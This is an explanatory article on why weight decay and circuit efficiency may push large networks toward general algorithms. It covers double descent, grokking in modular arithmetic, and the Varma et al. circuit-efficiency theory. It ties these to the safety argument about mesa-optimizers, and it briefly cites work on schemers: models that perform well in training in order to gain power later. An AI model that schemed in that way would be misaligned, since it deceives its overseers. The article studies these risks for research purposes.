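# Weight decay and circuit efficiency as a source of compression pressure in large neural networks

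## Where could pressure toward reusable algorithms come from when parameters are plentiful?

Weight decay shrinks every weight in a neural network by a small fraction at each training step. It is one of several candidate explanations for why large networks often learn general rules even when they have enough parameters to memorize their training data. This matters for AI safety because some researchers expect training to favor compact programs, and a program that searches possible actions for those that best serve a goal is a compact way to produce complicated behavior. It is less clear why training would favor compactness in a network that has parameters to spare.

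### Training, loss and weight decay

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixels and gives each class a score, called a logit. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how bad the outputs are on the training examples, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples for each step.

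Write θ for the list of all weights, L for the loss on the current batch, ∇L for its gradient and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. SGD with weight decay is then

θ_new = (1 − λ)θ − α∇L(θ)

where λ is the fraction that each weight loses per step. The parameter norm, ‖θ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and weight decay pulls it down. For plain SGD the link is exact. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that the rule takes the same steps as training without decay on the loss L + (λ′/2)‖θ‖², provided that λ′ = λ/α. The gradient of the added term is λ′θ, and multiplying it by α gives back λθ. Researchers call the added term an L2 penalty, and many use the two names interchangeably.

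With Adam, a popular optimizer, the two come apart. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient too, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, takes the shrinking out of this scaling:

θ_new = θ − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

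Here η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the gradients, v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In this form, weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for training language models. With that value and a learning rate of 0.0003, each weight shrinks by 0.003 percent per step.

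No L2 penalty reproduces the steps of AdamW. Loshchilov and Hutter show that if the scaling factors stay fixed, decoupled decay corresponds to a penalty on a weighted sum of squares, in which weights with large typical gradients count for more. In real optimizers the factors change at every step, so this result is only a guide to intuition. Still, it is a reason to be careful about saying that weight decay selects for a small norm, which is only approximately true under AdamW.

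### Tables and algorithms

A network trained to add two numbers between 0 and 99 could store the answer to each training pair, like a lookup table. Or it could implement addition with carrying, which reuses the single-digit sums and a carry rule for all 10,000 ordered pairs. Both methods give the same outputs on the training pairs, so their loss is the same. The lookup table fails on pairs that were absent from training, but gradient descent never computes a loss on those.

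Under parameter scarcity, a network has too few parameters to hold the table, so it can get all the answers right only by using the algorithm. Many networks are instead overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) points out that modern networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, which contain no rule to learn. Fitting every training example, so that the training error is zero, is called interpolation.

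Whether parameters are plentiful depends on the dataset as much as on the network, so a very large network can still have too few. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) estimate that interpolation takes roughly as many parameters as the number of training examples multiplied by the number of outputs. ImageNet has about a million images in a thousand classes, so interpolating it would take around a billion parameters, more than many of the networks previously trained on it had.

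### The case for compressed policies

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known version of the safety argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The base optimizer is the training algorithm that produced the model. Some tasks require a very complex policy, meaning a complex mapping from situations to actions. They argue that base optimizers are generally biased toward less complex models, and that a mesa-optimizer is a compressed version of the policy it carries out, because the weights need to encode only how to search for good actions, and the search then produces the details of the policy. Chess has a vast number of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics,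 works across all of them. A classifier trained on random noise, by contrast, is unlikely to benefit from compression.

Their simplest example is a model that must output a path from start to finish through a maze, with only one maze in its training environment. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn has a high description length (it takes many bits to specify). A general procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. A base optimizer that selects for low description length might therefore produce a mesa-optimizer that can solve all mazes, even though it trained on only one.

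In the maze example, the path-finder and the list of turns both solve the training maze, so only the preference for a short description favors the path-finder. A large network has ample room for the list, since a thousand turns with four options each take 2,000 bits and the network may have a billion weights. Nothing in the example would then favor the path-finder unless some pressure toward shorter descriptions applies even when capacity is plentiful.

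Hubinger and colleagues name three sources of bias toward simplicity. The first is limited model capacity. A model's size puts a hard limit on the complexity of the functions it can represent, so a base optimizer that selects for performance favors compressed policies, which achieve more within that limit. The second is an explicit penalty, which may come from parameter regularization, such as weight decay, or from architectural constraints, such as sparse connections and weights shared between parts of the network. The third is an implicit bias of the architecture. They cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without regularization.

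Limited capacity no longer creates this pressure when parameters are plentiful. If the lookup table fits with room to spare, replacing it with an algorithm frees weights the network doesn't need. Explicit penalties such as weight decay still apply. Weight decay acts on the size of the weights, whatever their number, so it keeps shrinking them in a network of any width. Weight sharing also still produces reuse, but only in the form the engineer chose in advance. Implicit bias remains too, and both the optimizer and the architecture may contribute to it.

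In a large network, the argument for compression pressure has to rest on penalties and implicit biases, neither of which directly favors short descriptions. Weight decay favors mechanisms that produce large logits from small weights, which may or may not be short programs. Hubinger and colleagues were cautious about how far realistic training selects for mesa-optimizers. They noted that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input independently, is never a mesa-optimizer. They also observed that deep learning lacks a source of compression that evolution has, because evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly and so has to be economical, while gradient descent sets every weight directly.

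### Double descent

The best-known evidence that simplicity still matters when parameters are plentiful comes from double descent. Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, test error first falls because the model captures more of the real pattern, then rises because it begins to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues found that test error peaks at about the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just barely fit the training data exactly, and falls again as the model grows further, often to below its earlier minimum.

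At the threshold, where a polynomial has just enough coefficients to fit every training point, effectively one curve passes through them all, and it may have to swing wildly to do so. With many more coefficients than points, infinitely many curves pass through them, and some of these are smooth. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) shows a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, that passes through every point and still tracks the true function closely. A larger class of functions contains interpolating solutions with a smaller norm, and Belkin and colleagues measured this by fitting ten data points with a simple network whose first layer was random and fixed. The norm of the fitted coefficients, suitably scaled, fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother.

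In those experiments, however, Belkin and colleagues built the preference in explicitly by choosing the solution with the smallest norm when many fitted the data. For networks in which all the weights learn, they said only that their results were compatible with a conjectured small-norm bias in the usual training algorithms. Nakkiran and colleagues then found the second descent in such networks, including standard image classifiers and transformers for translation. Their default setup had no weight decay, so if a preference for simpler solutions produced the second descent there, that preference was implicit. They also found that test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single long training run of a fixed-size network.

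Evan Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* argues that simplicity still matters as models grow. Among models with zero training error, he argued, the larger ones generalize better. Since they all fit the data equally well, the improvement must come from the inductive biases of SGD, the preferences of training that do not come from the data. If those biases are approximately a preference for simplicity, larger models are simpler than smaller ones. He was referring to a model's "essential complexity", which excludes the large amount of noise in its weights, rather than the length of the shortest program that would print them. The argument matters for safety because he had already concluded, in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, that such biases create strong incentives for mesa-optimization, since optimizers are simple, compressed policies.

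Some measurements also give decent support to the claim that larger models can be simpler. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) finds that effective dimensionality, a measure of how many parameters the data determine, falls as models grow past the threshold, and that it tracks generalization well among models with near-zero training loss. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) counts the effective parameters a network uses on unseen examples and similarly finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible at a similar training error. These results give weaker support to the step to mesa-optimizers, since none of the measures is the length of a program.

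The main reply in the comments under Hubinger's post was that double descent appears only in networks trained far longer than necessary. With early stopping, which halts training when performance on held-out data stops improving, the peak disappears and larger models are better throughout. The commenter objected to the idea that, past some sharp threshold, size stops helping by improving the fit and starts helping by improving the bias. Nakkiran and colleagues largely support this reply, reporting that many of their effects often vanish with optimal early stopping, although a peak remained in one setting, for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise. OpenAI's *deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, also links double descent to training without early stopping or regularization. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares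 and van der Schaar, 2025) suggests that this may be why double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with scale.

Larger networks can still have an advantage when training stops early. In one experiment in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), the largest networks were no better than small ones after very long training, but clearly better at their best checkpoint. However, this advantage alone doesn't show that the larger networks found simpler solutions. Hubinger's comparison holds the training error at zero, and he accepted that larger models can be more complex before they reach that point. If a model stops before it interpolates the training data, its advantage may come from a better fit, a simpler solution, or both.

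The peak may also arise partly because training settles on one set of weights. Hubinger sketched a Bayesian version of his argument, in which training picks the single most probable hypothesis from a growing class, and a commenter asked whether double descent would survive if one averaged over hypotheses instead. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) reports a similar test. Using image classifiers trained on completely random labels, it compares ordinary SGD with an average over many networks sampled under a Gaussian prior, which makes small weights more probable. Near the threshold, SGD had a test loss of 8.66, while the average had 2.30, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability. The average showed no pronounced peak. But a Gaussian prior is a form of norm penalty, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of averaging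 from that of regularization, and Cheng and Spiegel consider double descent still not well understood in general.

### Two kinds of simplicity argument

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two ways training could favor simple models. The report is about schemers, models that perform well in training as a means to gain power later, but the distinction applies to any claim that training prefers simplicity. First, simplicity can contribute to reward, because a model with a simpler goal needs fewer parameters to store it and can use the parameters it saves to get a higher reward. Second, training can select for simplicity in addition to reward, so that of two models that score equally well, training favors the simpler one.

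The contributor argument depends on parameters being scarce, because freeing some raises the reward only if the network was short of them. The argument that training squeezes more performance out of limited capacity is of this type. Weight decay and implicit bias fall under the extra-criterion argument, which applies even when parameters are plentiful. Carlsmith suggests that the second descent within a single training run may be an example. After the training error has reached zero, further training still finds a model that generalizes better, perhaps because the inductive biases have had more time to work.

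Hubinger objected, in discussion with Carlsmith, that the two views are duals, since finding the model with the highest reward at fixed biases gives the same answer, with the right constants, as finding the model that does best on the biases at fixed loss. Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes the choice of view irrelevant. He would predict a house purchase from the price if the buyer searched very hard for the cheapest house and also had other, poorly understood tastes. The duality also does little to support the capacity argument, because a limit that does not bind has no effect on the solution in either formulation, while a penalty on the norm still has an effect after the training error reaches zero.

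Weight decay is the easiest of the extra criteria to study because it is an explicit term in the update rule and experimenters can vary its strength. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, connect it to grokking, a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is nearly perfect. Weight decay speeds up that rise, and they speculate that it does so by hindering solutions that rely on memorization.

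## Why would weight decay favor a general algorithm over a memorized table?

The leading explanation is that, once the training set is large enough, a general algorithm produces the same logits as a memorized table with smaller weights. It comes from studies of grokking in small networks that learn arithmetic. Researchers already know the rules of arithmetic, so they can look inside a network to check whether it has learned a rule or only stored the answers.

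### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in tables of mathematical operations. One table was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so the number after 96 is 0. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

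Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved for the first 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly perfect after almost a million. The network had about 400,000 parameters and fewer than 5,000 training examples, so a shortage of parameters can't explain why it stopped relying on memorization.

The delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that let a network generalize at all. One table listed the results of combining permutations of five objects. When networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of it, each percentage point of data that Power and colleagues removed increased the time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95 percent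 of the table.

On the permutation table, they also compared several changes to training, including added noise, different learning rates and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Weight decay had the largest effect. With it, the networks needed less than half as many examples as with most of the other changes. Decay that pulled the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero worked almost as well. They inferred that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because small weights suit such tasks. The division run used no weight decay, so something else can also produce grokking.

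### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so weight decay shrank each weight by 0.1 percent per step. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. The network memorized quickly and generalized after about 10,000 epochs.

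The algorithm they found in its weights treats addition as rotation. Place the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, so that each number corresponds to an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and passing a full turn has the same effect as the modulus. For example, 100 plus 20 gives 120/113 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 7/113 of a turn, and 7 is the correct answer. For inputs a and b, the network does the following:

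1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, maps a to cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and does the same for b. Here w_k = 2πk/113, and k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. This network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.
2. The attention heads, which combine information from the two input positions, and the neurons after them multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, w_k(a+b). The cosine is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines. For the sine, the network multiplies the sine of each angle by the cosine of the other and adds the two results.
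3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))sin(w_k c).
4. The network adds these cosines over the five frequencies, with some weighting, and the total is the logit for c.

If c is correct, a+b−c is 0 or 113, and every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is far below the correct answer's.

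A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues also split the logits into waves of different frequencies. Deleting any key frequency raised the loss considerably, while deleting all the other frequencies lowered it by 70 percent. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four key frequencies.

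This made it possible to follow the algorithm during training, before it affected test accuracy. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, and it falls as the general algorithm gets stronger. Excluded loss is the training loss when the key frequencies are removed. A memorized table spreads over all frequencies and depends little on those five, so excluded loss stays low while the network relies on the table and rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

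Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was switching from the table to the algorithm on its training examples, with no visible change in accuracy. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost what remained of the table, and test loss suddenly dropped. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly in the second period and sharply in the third. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers usually derive measures like excluded and restricted loss from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. These measures show that the algorithm grew gradually, but nobody could have used them to predict when test loss would drop.

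When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay, the network did not grok and excluded loss never rose, so it apparently did not form the general algorithm. Dropout worked in place of weight decay, but an L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, did not work at any of the three strengths they tried. Engineers use L1 penalties to get networks with few nonzero weights. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay and dropout encourage a network to spread its computation out, as the rotation algorithm requires, while L1 concentrates it in a few neurons. If so, pressure toward fewer nonzero weights worked against the general algorithm here.

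### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned these observations into a theory. It uses "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that computes logits from inputs. A network can contain several circuits, whose logits add up. A memorizing circuit fits only the training examples, while a generalizing circuit computes the underlying rule and so also fits unseen examples. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits for the same parameter norm.

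The theory starts from the loss with an L2 penalty:

L(θ) = −(1/D) Σ log[exp(o_y\*(x)) / Σ_y exp(o_y(x))] + (λ′/2)‖θ‖²

The first sum runs over the D training examples, o_y(x) is the logit for answer y on input x, y\* is the correct answer, and λ′ is the strength of the penalty. The first term is the usual cross-entropy classification loss. For one example it equals log(1 + Σ exp(o_y − o_y\*)), where the sum runs over the wrong answers. Once the network gets the example right, all the differences o_y − o_y\* are negative. Doubling every logit then doubles these differences, which lowers the loss, but never to zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps scaling up the logits, which usually means enlarging the weights, until the increase in the penalty cancels the reduction in cross-entropy.

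Suppose a network contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and both fit the training data. The cross-entropy on the training set depends only on the sum of their logits, but the weight decay penalty also depends on which circuit produces them. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, the network can strengthen it and weaken the other, keeping the same logits on the training set with a smaller weight norm. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by replacing the memorizing circuit, even though that circuit makes no mistakes on the training data.

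Varma and colleagues work this out in a simple model. Circuit i has norm P_i at its standard strength, and the network multiplies the circuit's logits by a factor w_i. They assume that the circuit's norm then becomes w_i^(1/κ)·P_i, as it would in a simple network of κ layers, where multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. If all circuits give the same logits on the training data, the best solution minimizes the sum of w_i^(2/κ)·P_i² for a given total of the w_i.

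When κ is 2 or more, the added weight-decay penalty for strengthening a circuit does not rise as the circuit grows, so the most efficient circuit produces all of the logits. When κ is below 2, every circuit produces a share of the logits proportional to P_i^(−2κ/(2−κ)). For example, the exponent is −3 when κ = 1.2. If the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm of the generalizing circuit for the same logits, the generalizing circuit then produces eight times as much of the logits and has eight times as much of the squared norm.

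Efficiency explains why the network ends up relying on the generalizing circuit, but not why this happens late in training. The theory explains the delay with three conditions: a generalizing circuit exists alongside the memorizing one, it is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked in a simulation that these conditions are enough. They replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables. Both were correct on the training data, but on the test data one was correct and the other was confidently wrong. Gradient descent adjusted only the strength of each table, which was the product of two numbers. Giving one of those numbers a small starting value made learning slow.

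| Simulation | Norm of generalizing circuit | Norm of memorizing circuit | Starting value for generalizing circuit | Starting value for memorizing circuit | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Falls after a long delay |
| Generalizing circuit less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Stays high |
| Both learned equally fast | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Falls together with training loss |

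In the first simulation, the generalizing circuit began to grow noticeably at about step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing one, and the total norm fell. The efficiencies and speeds were inputs, so the simulation shows only that these ingredients are enough to produce this behavior. It is not evidence that real networks have them.

Varma and colleagues saw a similar sequence in one real training run, chosen at random. The norm peaked at about step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. By step 1,500 the generalizing circuit gave the correct answers larger logits than the memorizing circuit did, and test loss started to fall at step 3,500. For part of this time the logits of both circuits rose while the norm fell, so both circuits became more efficient, possibly because the network was losing irrelevant weights.

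Later measurements also mostly show that the norm falls as grokking networks generalize. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm when generalization began was typically 0.42 times its value at memorization. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) also finds a fall in grokking, but it finds a marked rise in a pattern it calls progression, which differs from grokking in its training accuracy when the network generalizes. So efficiency is probably not the only reason a generalizing circuit can take over.

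### The critical dataset size

So far, the theory assumes that the generalizing circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues argue that this depends on the number of training examples. If a network trained on D examples already predicts a new example correctly, it can keep the same logits and norm when that example is added to the training set. If it gets the new example wrong, it has to change, and it will probably need a larger norm to fit all the examples as well as before. A generalizing circuit predicts every new example correctly, so its efficiency should not depend on D. A memorizing circuit nearly always gets new examples wrong, so its efficiency should fall as D grows.

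With only a few examples, memorizing should be more efficient than computing a general rule. As the dataset grows, it should reach a critical size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Nanda and colleagues had made this argument informally, reasoning that the complexity of memorization grows with the training set while that of generalization stays constant, so the two must cross.

The crossover can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the generalizing circuit needs a squared norm of 500 to give every correct answer a logit of 10, while the table stores each example in separate weights and needs a squared norm of 2 per example for the same logit. For D examples the table needs 2D in total, which equals the circuit's 500 at D = 250. Weight decay favors the table below that size and the general rule above it. With 100 examples the table needs only 200, but with 1,000 it needs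 2,000, four times as much as the generalizing circuit.

The strength of weight decay does not change the crossover. With 1,000 examples and λ′ = 0.01, the penalties are 2.5 for the generalizing circuit and 10 for the table. With λ′ = 0.1, they are 25 and 100. The table's penalty is four times as large in both cases, and at 250 examples the two penalties are equal for any λ′. Stronger decay can still make the switch happen sooner.

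This calculation holds the logits fixed, but in a real network stronger weight decay also lowers the logits at which training settles. In the model of Varma and colleagues, this shrinks both circuits' norms by the same factor, so the crossover does not move. If the table's norm scaled differently with its logits than the generalizing circuit's norm did, the crossover could shift with the strength of decay. Testing whether the crossover is independent of decay strength therefore also tests whether the two kinds of circuit scale alike.

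The calculation does not include the number of parameters, so the argument can apply when parameters are plentiful. Network size might still matter indirectly. Belkin and colleagues found that the norm of an interpolating solution fell as they added features, so both the table and the generalizing circuit could need a smaller weight norm in a larger network. Varma and colleagues used one size of transformer in all their experiments, so their results do not show whether the critical dataset size changes with width.

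### Testing the theory

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on addition modulo 113, using one-layer transformers trained with AdamW. The theory treats weight decay as an L2 penalty, which is only approximately correct for AdamW.

The first prediction was that memorizing gets less efficient with more data while generalizing does not. The researchers trained some networks on completely random labels, so that those networks could only memorize. To get networks that only generalized, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the rotation algorithm produced more than 95 percent of the size of the logits. They then varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, which determines the starting weights. As predicted, for a given logit, the norm of the memorizing networks rose with dataset size, while the norm of the generalizing networks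 stayed flat.

The results also varied a great deal between seeds. Memorizing networks had a much wider range of norms than generalizing networks, and at the extremes some memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that many circuits can implement the same algorithm with different efficiencies, and that the starting weights determine which one gradient descent finds. In modular addition, for example, different sets of key frequencies may require different amounts of norm. If so, the critical dataset size would differ from run to run.

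The second and third predictions concern what Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorizing them becomes more efficient than using the rule, and the network should go back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table of sums until they were perfect, then continued training them on small subsets of it. Test accuracy then depended sharply on the size of the subset, staying high above a certain size and falling to nearly zero below it, although training accuracy remained perfect. The curves of test accuracy against subset size almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay. In further experiments on other modular operations and on permutations, many networks also ungrokked, and for most of the tasks the transition did not depend on the strength of weight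 decay.

Ungrokking is hard to explain by fit to the data alone. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks trained on nothing new. The rule they had already learned got every remaining example right, so the cross-entropy did not favor replacing it with a table. The experiment also shows that weight decay removes an algorithm when there are few examples, just as it removes a table when there are many.

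The fourth prediction was less firm because the theory did not specify whether, close to the critical size, one circuit would dominate or the network would settle on a mixture. A mixture would produce a late rise to middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained networks with 10 random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, hoping that chance differences between seeds would produce some evenly matched pairs of circuits. At least 6 of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, one with a test accuracy of 83 percent.

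Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55 percent after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million, until the norm suddenly dropped and accuracy rose to 100 percent, perhaps because gradient descent had found a more efficient generalizing circuit. Varma and colleagues expect that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalized fully with more training, so mixtures may often be temporary. Six cases in 200 show that semi-grokking can happen, but they support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. They are also hard to reconcile with the simple model, in which a network with two or more layers should rely entirely on one circuit.

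The critical dataset size depends on a network's starting weights. Networks that started from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 70 percent with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70 percent with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. In a related set of runs on reduced datasets, networks that started from the general solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so gradient descent had evidently failed to find the better solution from scratch. Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

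The independence from weight decay applies only to networks that have trained long enough to settle, and many experiments stop earlier. Nanda and colleagues found that networks learning addition modulo 53 never generalized with a weight decay of 1 but did with a weight decay of 5. They suggested that the table for so few pairs is small, so only stronger decay favors the general solution. Under the theory of Varma and colleagues, the strength of weight decay should not change which solution is favored, but the runs with weaker decay may have ended before the networks settled.

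*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a similar dependence on weight decay in a network of about 12,000 parameters that learned addition modulo 10. The network generalized in 20 percent of runs with no weight decay, 27 percent at 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and none at 1.0, where the decay was too strong for it to learn. The strength of weight decay can therefore determine whether a network finds the rule, even if it doesn't affect which solution is more efficient.

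Training time also matters for a recent challenge to the critical dataset size. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) puts the threshold for modular addition at about 25 percent of the table, because networks trained from scratch on less did not generalize. Singh and colleagues then trained networks to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus, and these networks generalized from 20 percent, even without weight decay. However, 20 percent of their table is about 2,300 examples, more than in any of the semi-grokking runs, some of which took millions of epochs to generalize. Singh and colleagues trained for at most 30,000 epochs, so their networks without a teacher might have generalized with more training. A teacher's probabilities also carry information about the rule that is missing from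 the correct answers alone.

### Limits of the theory

Varma and colleagues consider the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without weight decay, so the theory is incomplete. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent has an implicit bias that also favors the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the switch to that circuit depends on the sum of the two effects. That would explain why grokking slows as weight decay weakens but does not disappear. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes another case the theory does not cover, in which networks trained without weight decay generalized and then, after about 10 million steps on the same dataset, lost the ability.

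The theory also assumes that the generalizing circuit is learned slowly. Varma and colleagues could not explain why, or why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes the two problems as complementary, with Varma and colleagues' theory explaining which solution wins and a separate theory needed to explain how long the transition takes.

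The theory also includes only one constraint, the parameter norm. Circuits in a real network share limited room in its activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, and can interfere with one another. A circuit that adds little to the norm may still use much of this room or interfere with other circuits.

Modular arithmetic is also an unusually clean case because its circuits fall into two well-separated clusters. Networks learn the memorizing circuits quickly and the more efficient, generalizing circuits slowly. The explanation of the sudden jump in test accuracy depends on this gap. If there were many intermediate circuits, each slightly more general and efficient than the last, test accuracy could improve gradually under the same pressure, without grokking.

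Varma and colleagues expect the general ideas of circuits, efficiency and learning speed to carry over to realistic settings, but note that efficiency is less well defined there. In modular addition, the table and the algorithm each fit all the training data, so one can compare the norms they need to produce the same logits. A language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and none of them predicts the training text well by itself. A spelling circuit and a grammar circuit can't replace each other, so comparing their norms would not show which one weight decay favors.

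## Does falling weight norm cause delayed generalization?

The parameter norm usually falls while a grokking network switches from a memorized table to a general rule, as the circuit-efficiency theory predicts. But the fall could accompany the switch without causing it. If the falling norm causes the switch, a network that has memorized its data should move in whichever direction lowers its norm, the delay should depend on how fast the norm falls, and a network whose norm doesn't fall should not grok.

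### Norm minimization on the zero-loss set

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the idea with a model that has two weights and one training example. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that sum to 2 fit it exactly, so the solutions form a line, called the zero-loss set. Starting from weights of −1 and 1, training raises both equally until they are close to 0 and 2. The model now doubles the second number, so it would answer 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line to 1 and 1, where the model adds correctly. This is the point on the line nearest the origin, with a squared norm of 2 instead of 4. In Musat's runs, the training loss was very low after about 10 steps, while the test loss took a few hundred steps to fall that far, and longer with weaker decay.

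In a real network, the zero-loss set is a curved surface with many dimensions. Musat proves that, close to this surface, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it, so the loss can push the network back onto the surface but can't move it along the surface. Weight decay pulls the weights straight toward the origin. The loss cancels the part of this pull that would take the network off the surface, and the rest moves it along. With a penalty of (λ′/2)‖θ‖², the motion is approximately

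dθ/dt = −λ′ P(θ)θ

where P(θ) keeps only the directions that lie along the surface. The network therefore lowers its norm as steeply as it can without raising the loss, over a time proportional to 1/λ′. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) reach a very similar result in *A theoretical framework for grokking*, with a fast stage of fitting followed by a slow drift toward lower norm.

Musat's proof assumes a squared-error loss, a smooth network with enough weights to fit every example, perfect memorization, and infinitely small training steps and weight decay. Most of the grokking experiments on modular addition used cross-entropy, which never reaches zero at finite weights, so strictly speaking those experiments have no zero-loss set. Musat also tested the prediction in small two-layer networks that learned modular addition with a squared-error loss. The networks' updates matched the norm-lowering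 direction most closely during the late rise in generalization.

The theorem describes where weight decay moves the network, but a lower norm does not always mean better generalization. If the true rule behind Musat's single example had been "double the second number", the model would have been right at 0 and 2, and weight decay would have moved it to a wrong answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) also derives delayed generalization only under extra conditions. The network must stay near the best-fitting solutions long enough, and its architecture and data must make its outputs vary less across nearby inputs as training continues.

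### The delay law

If weight decay drives the switch, its strength should set the length of the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a preprint, proposes the formula

T_grok − T_mem = Θ((1/γ) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²))

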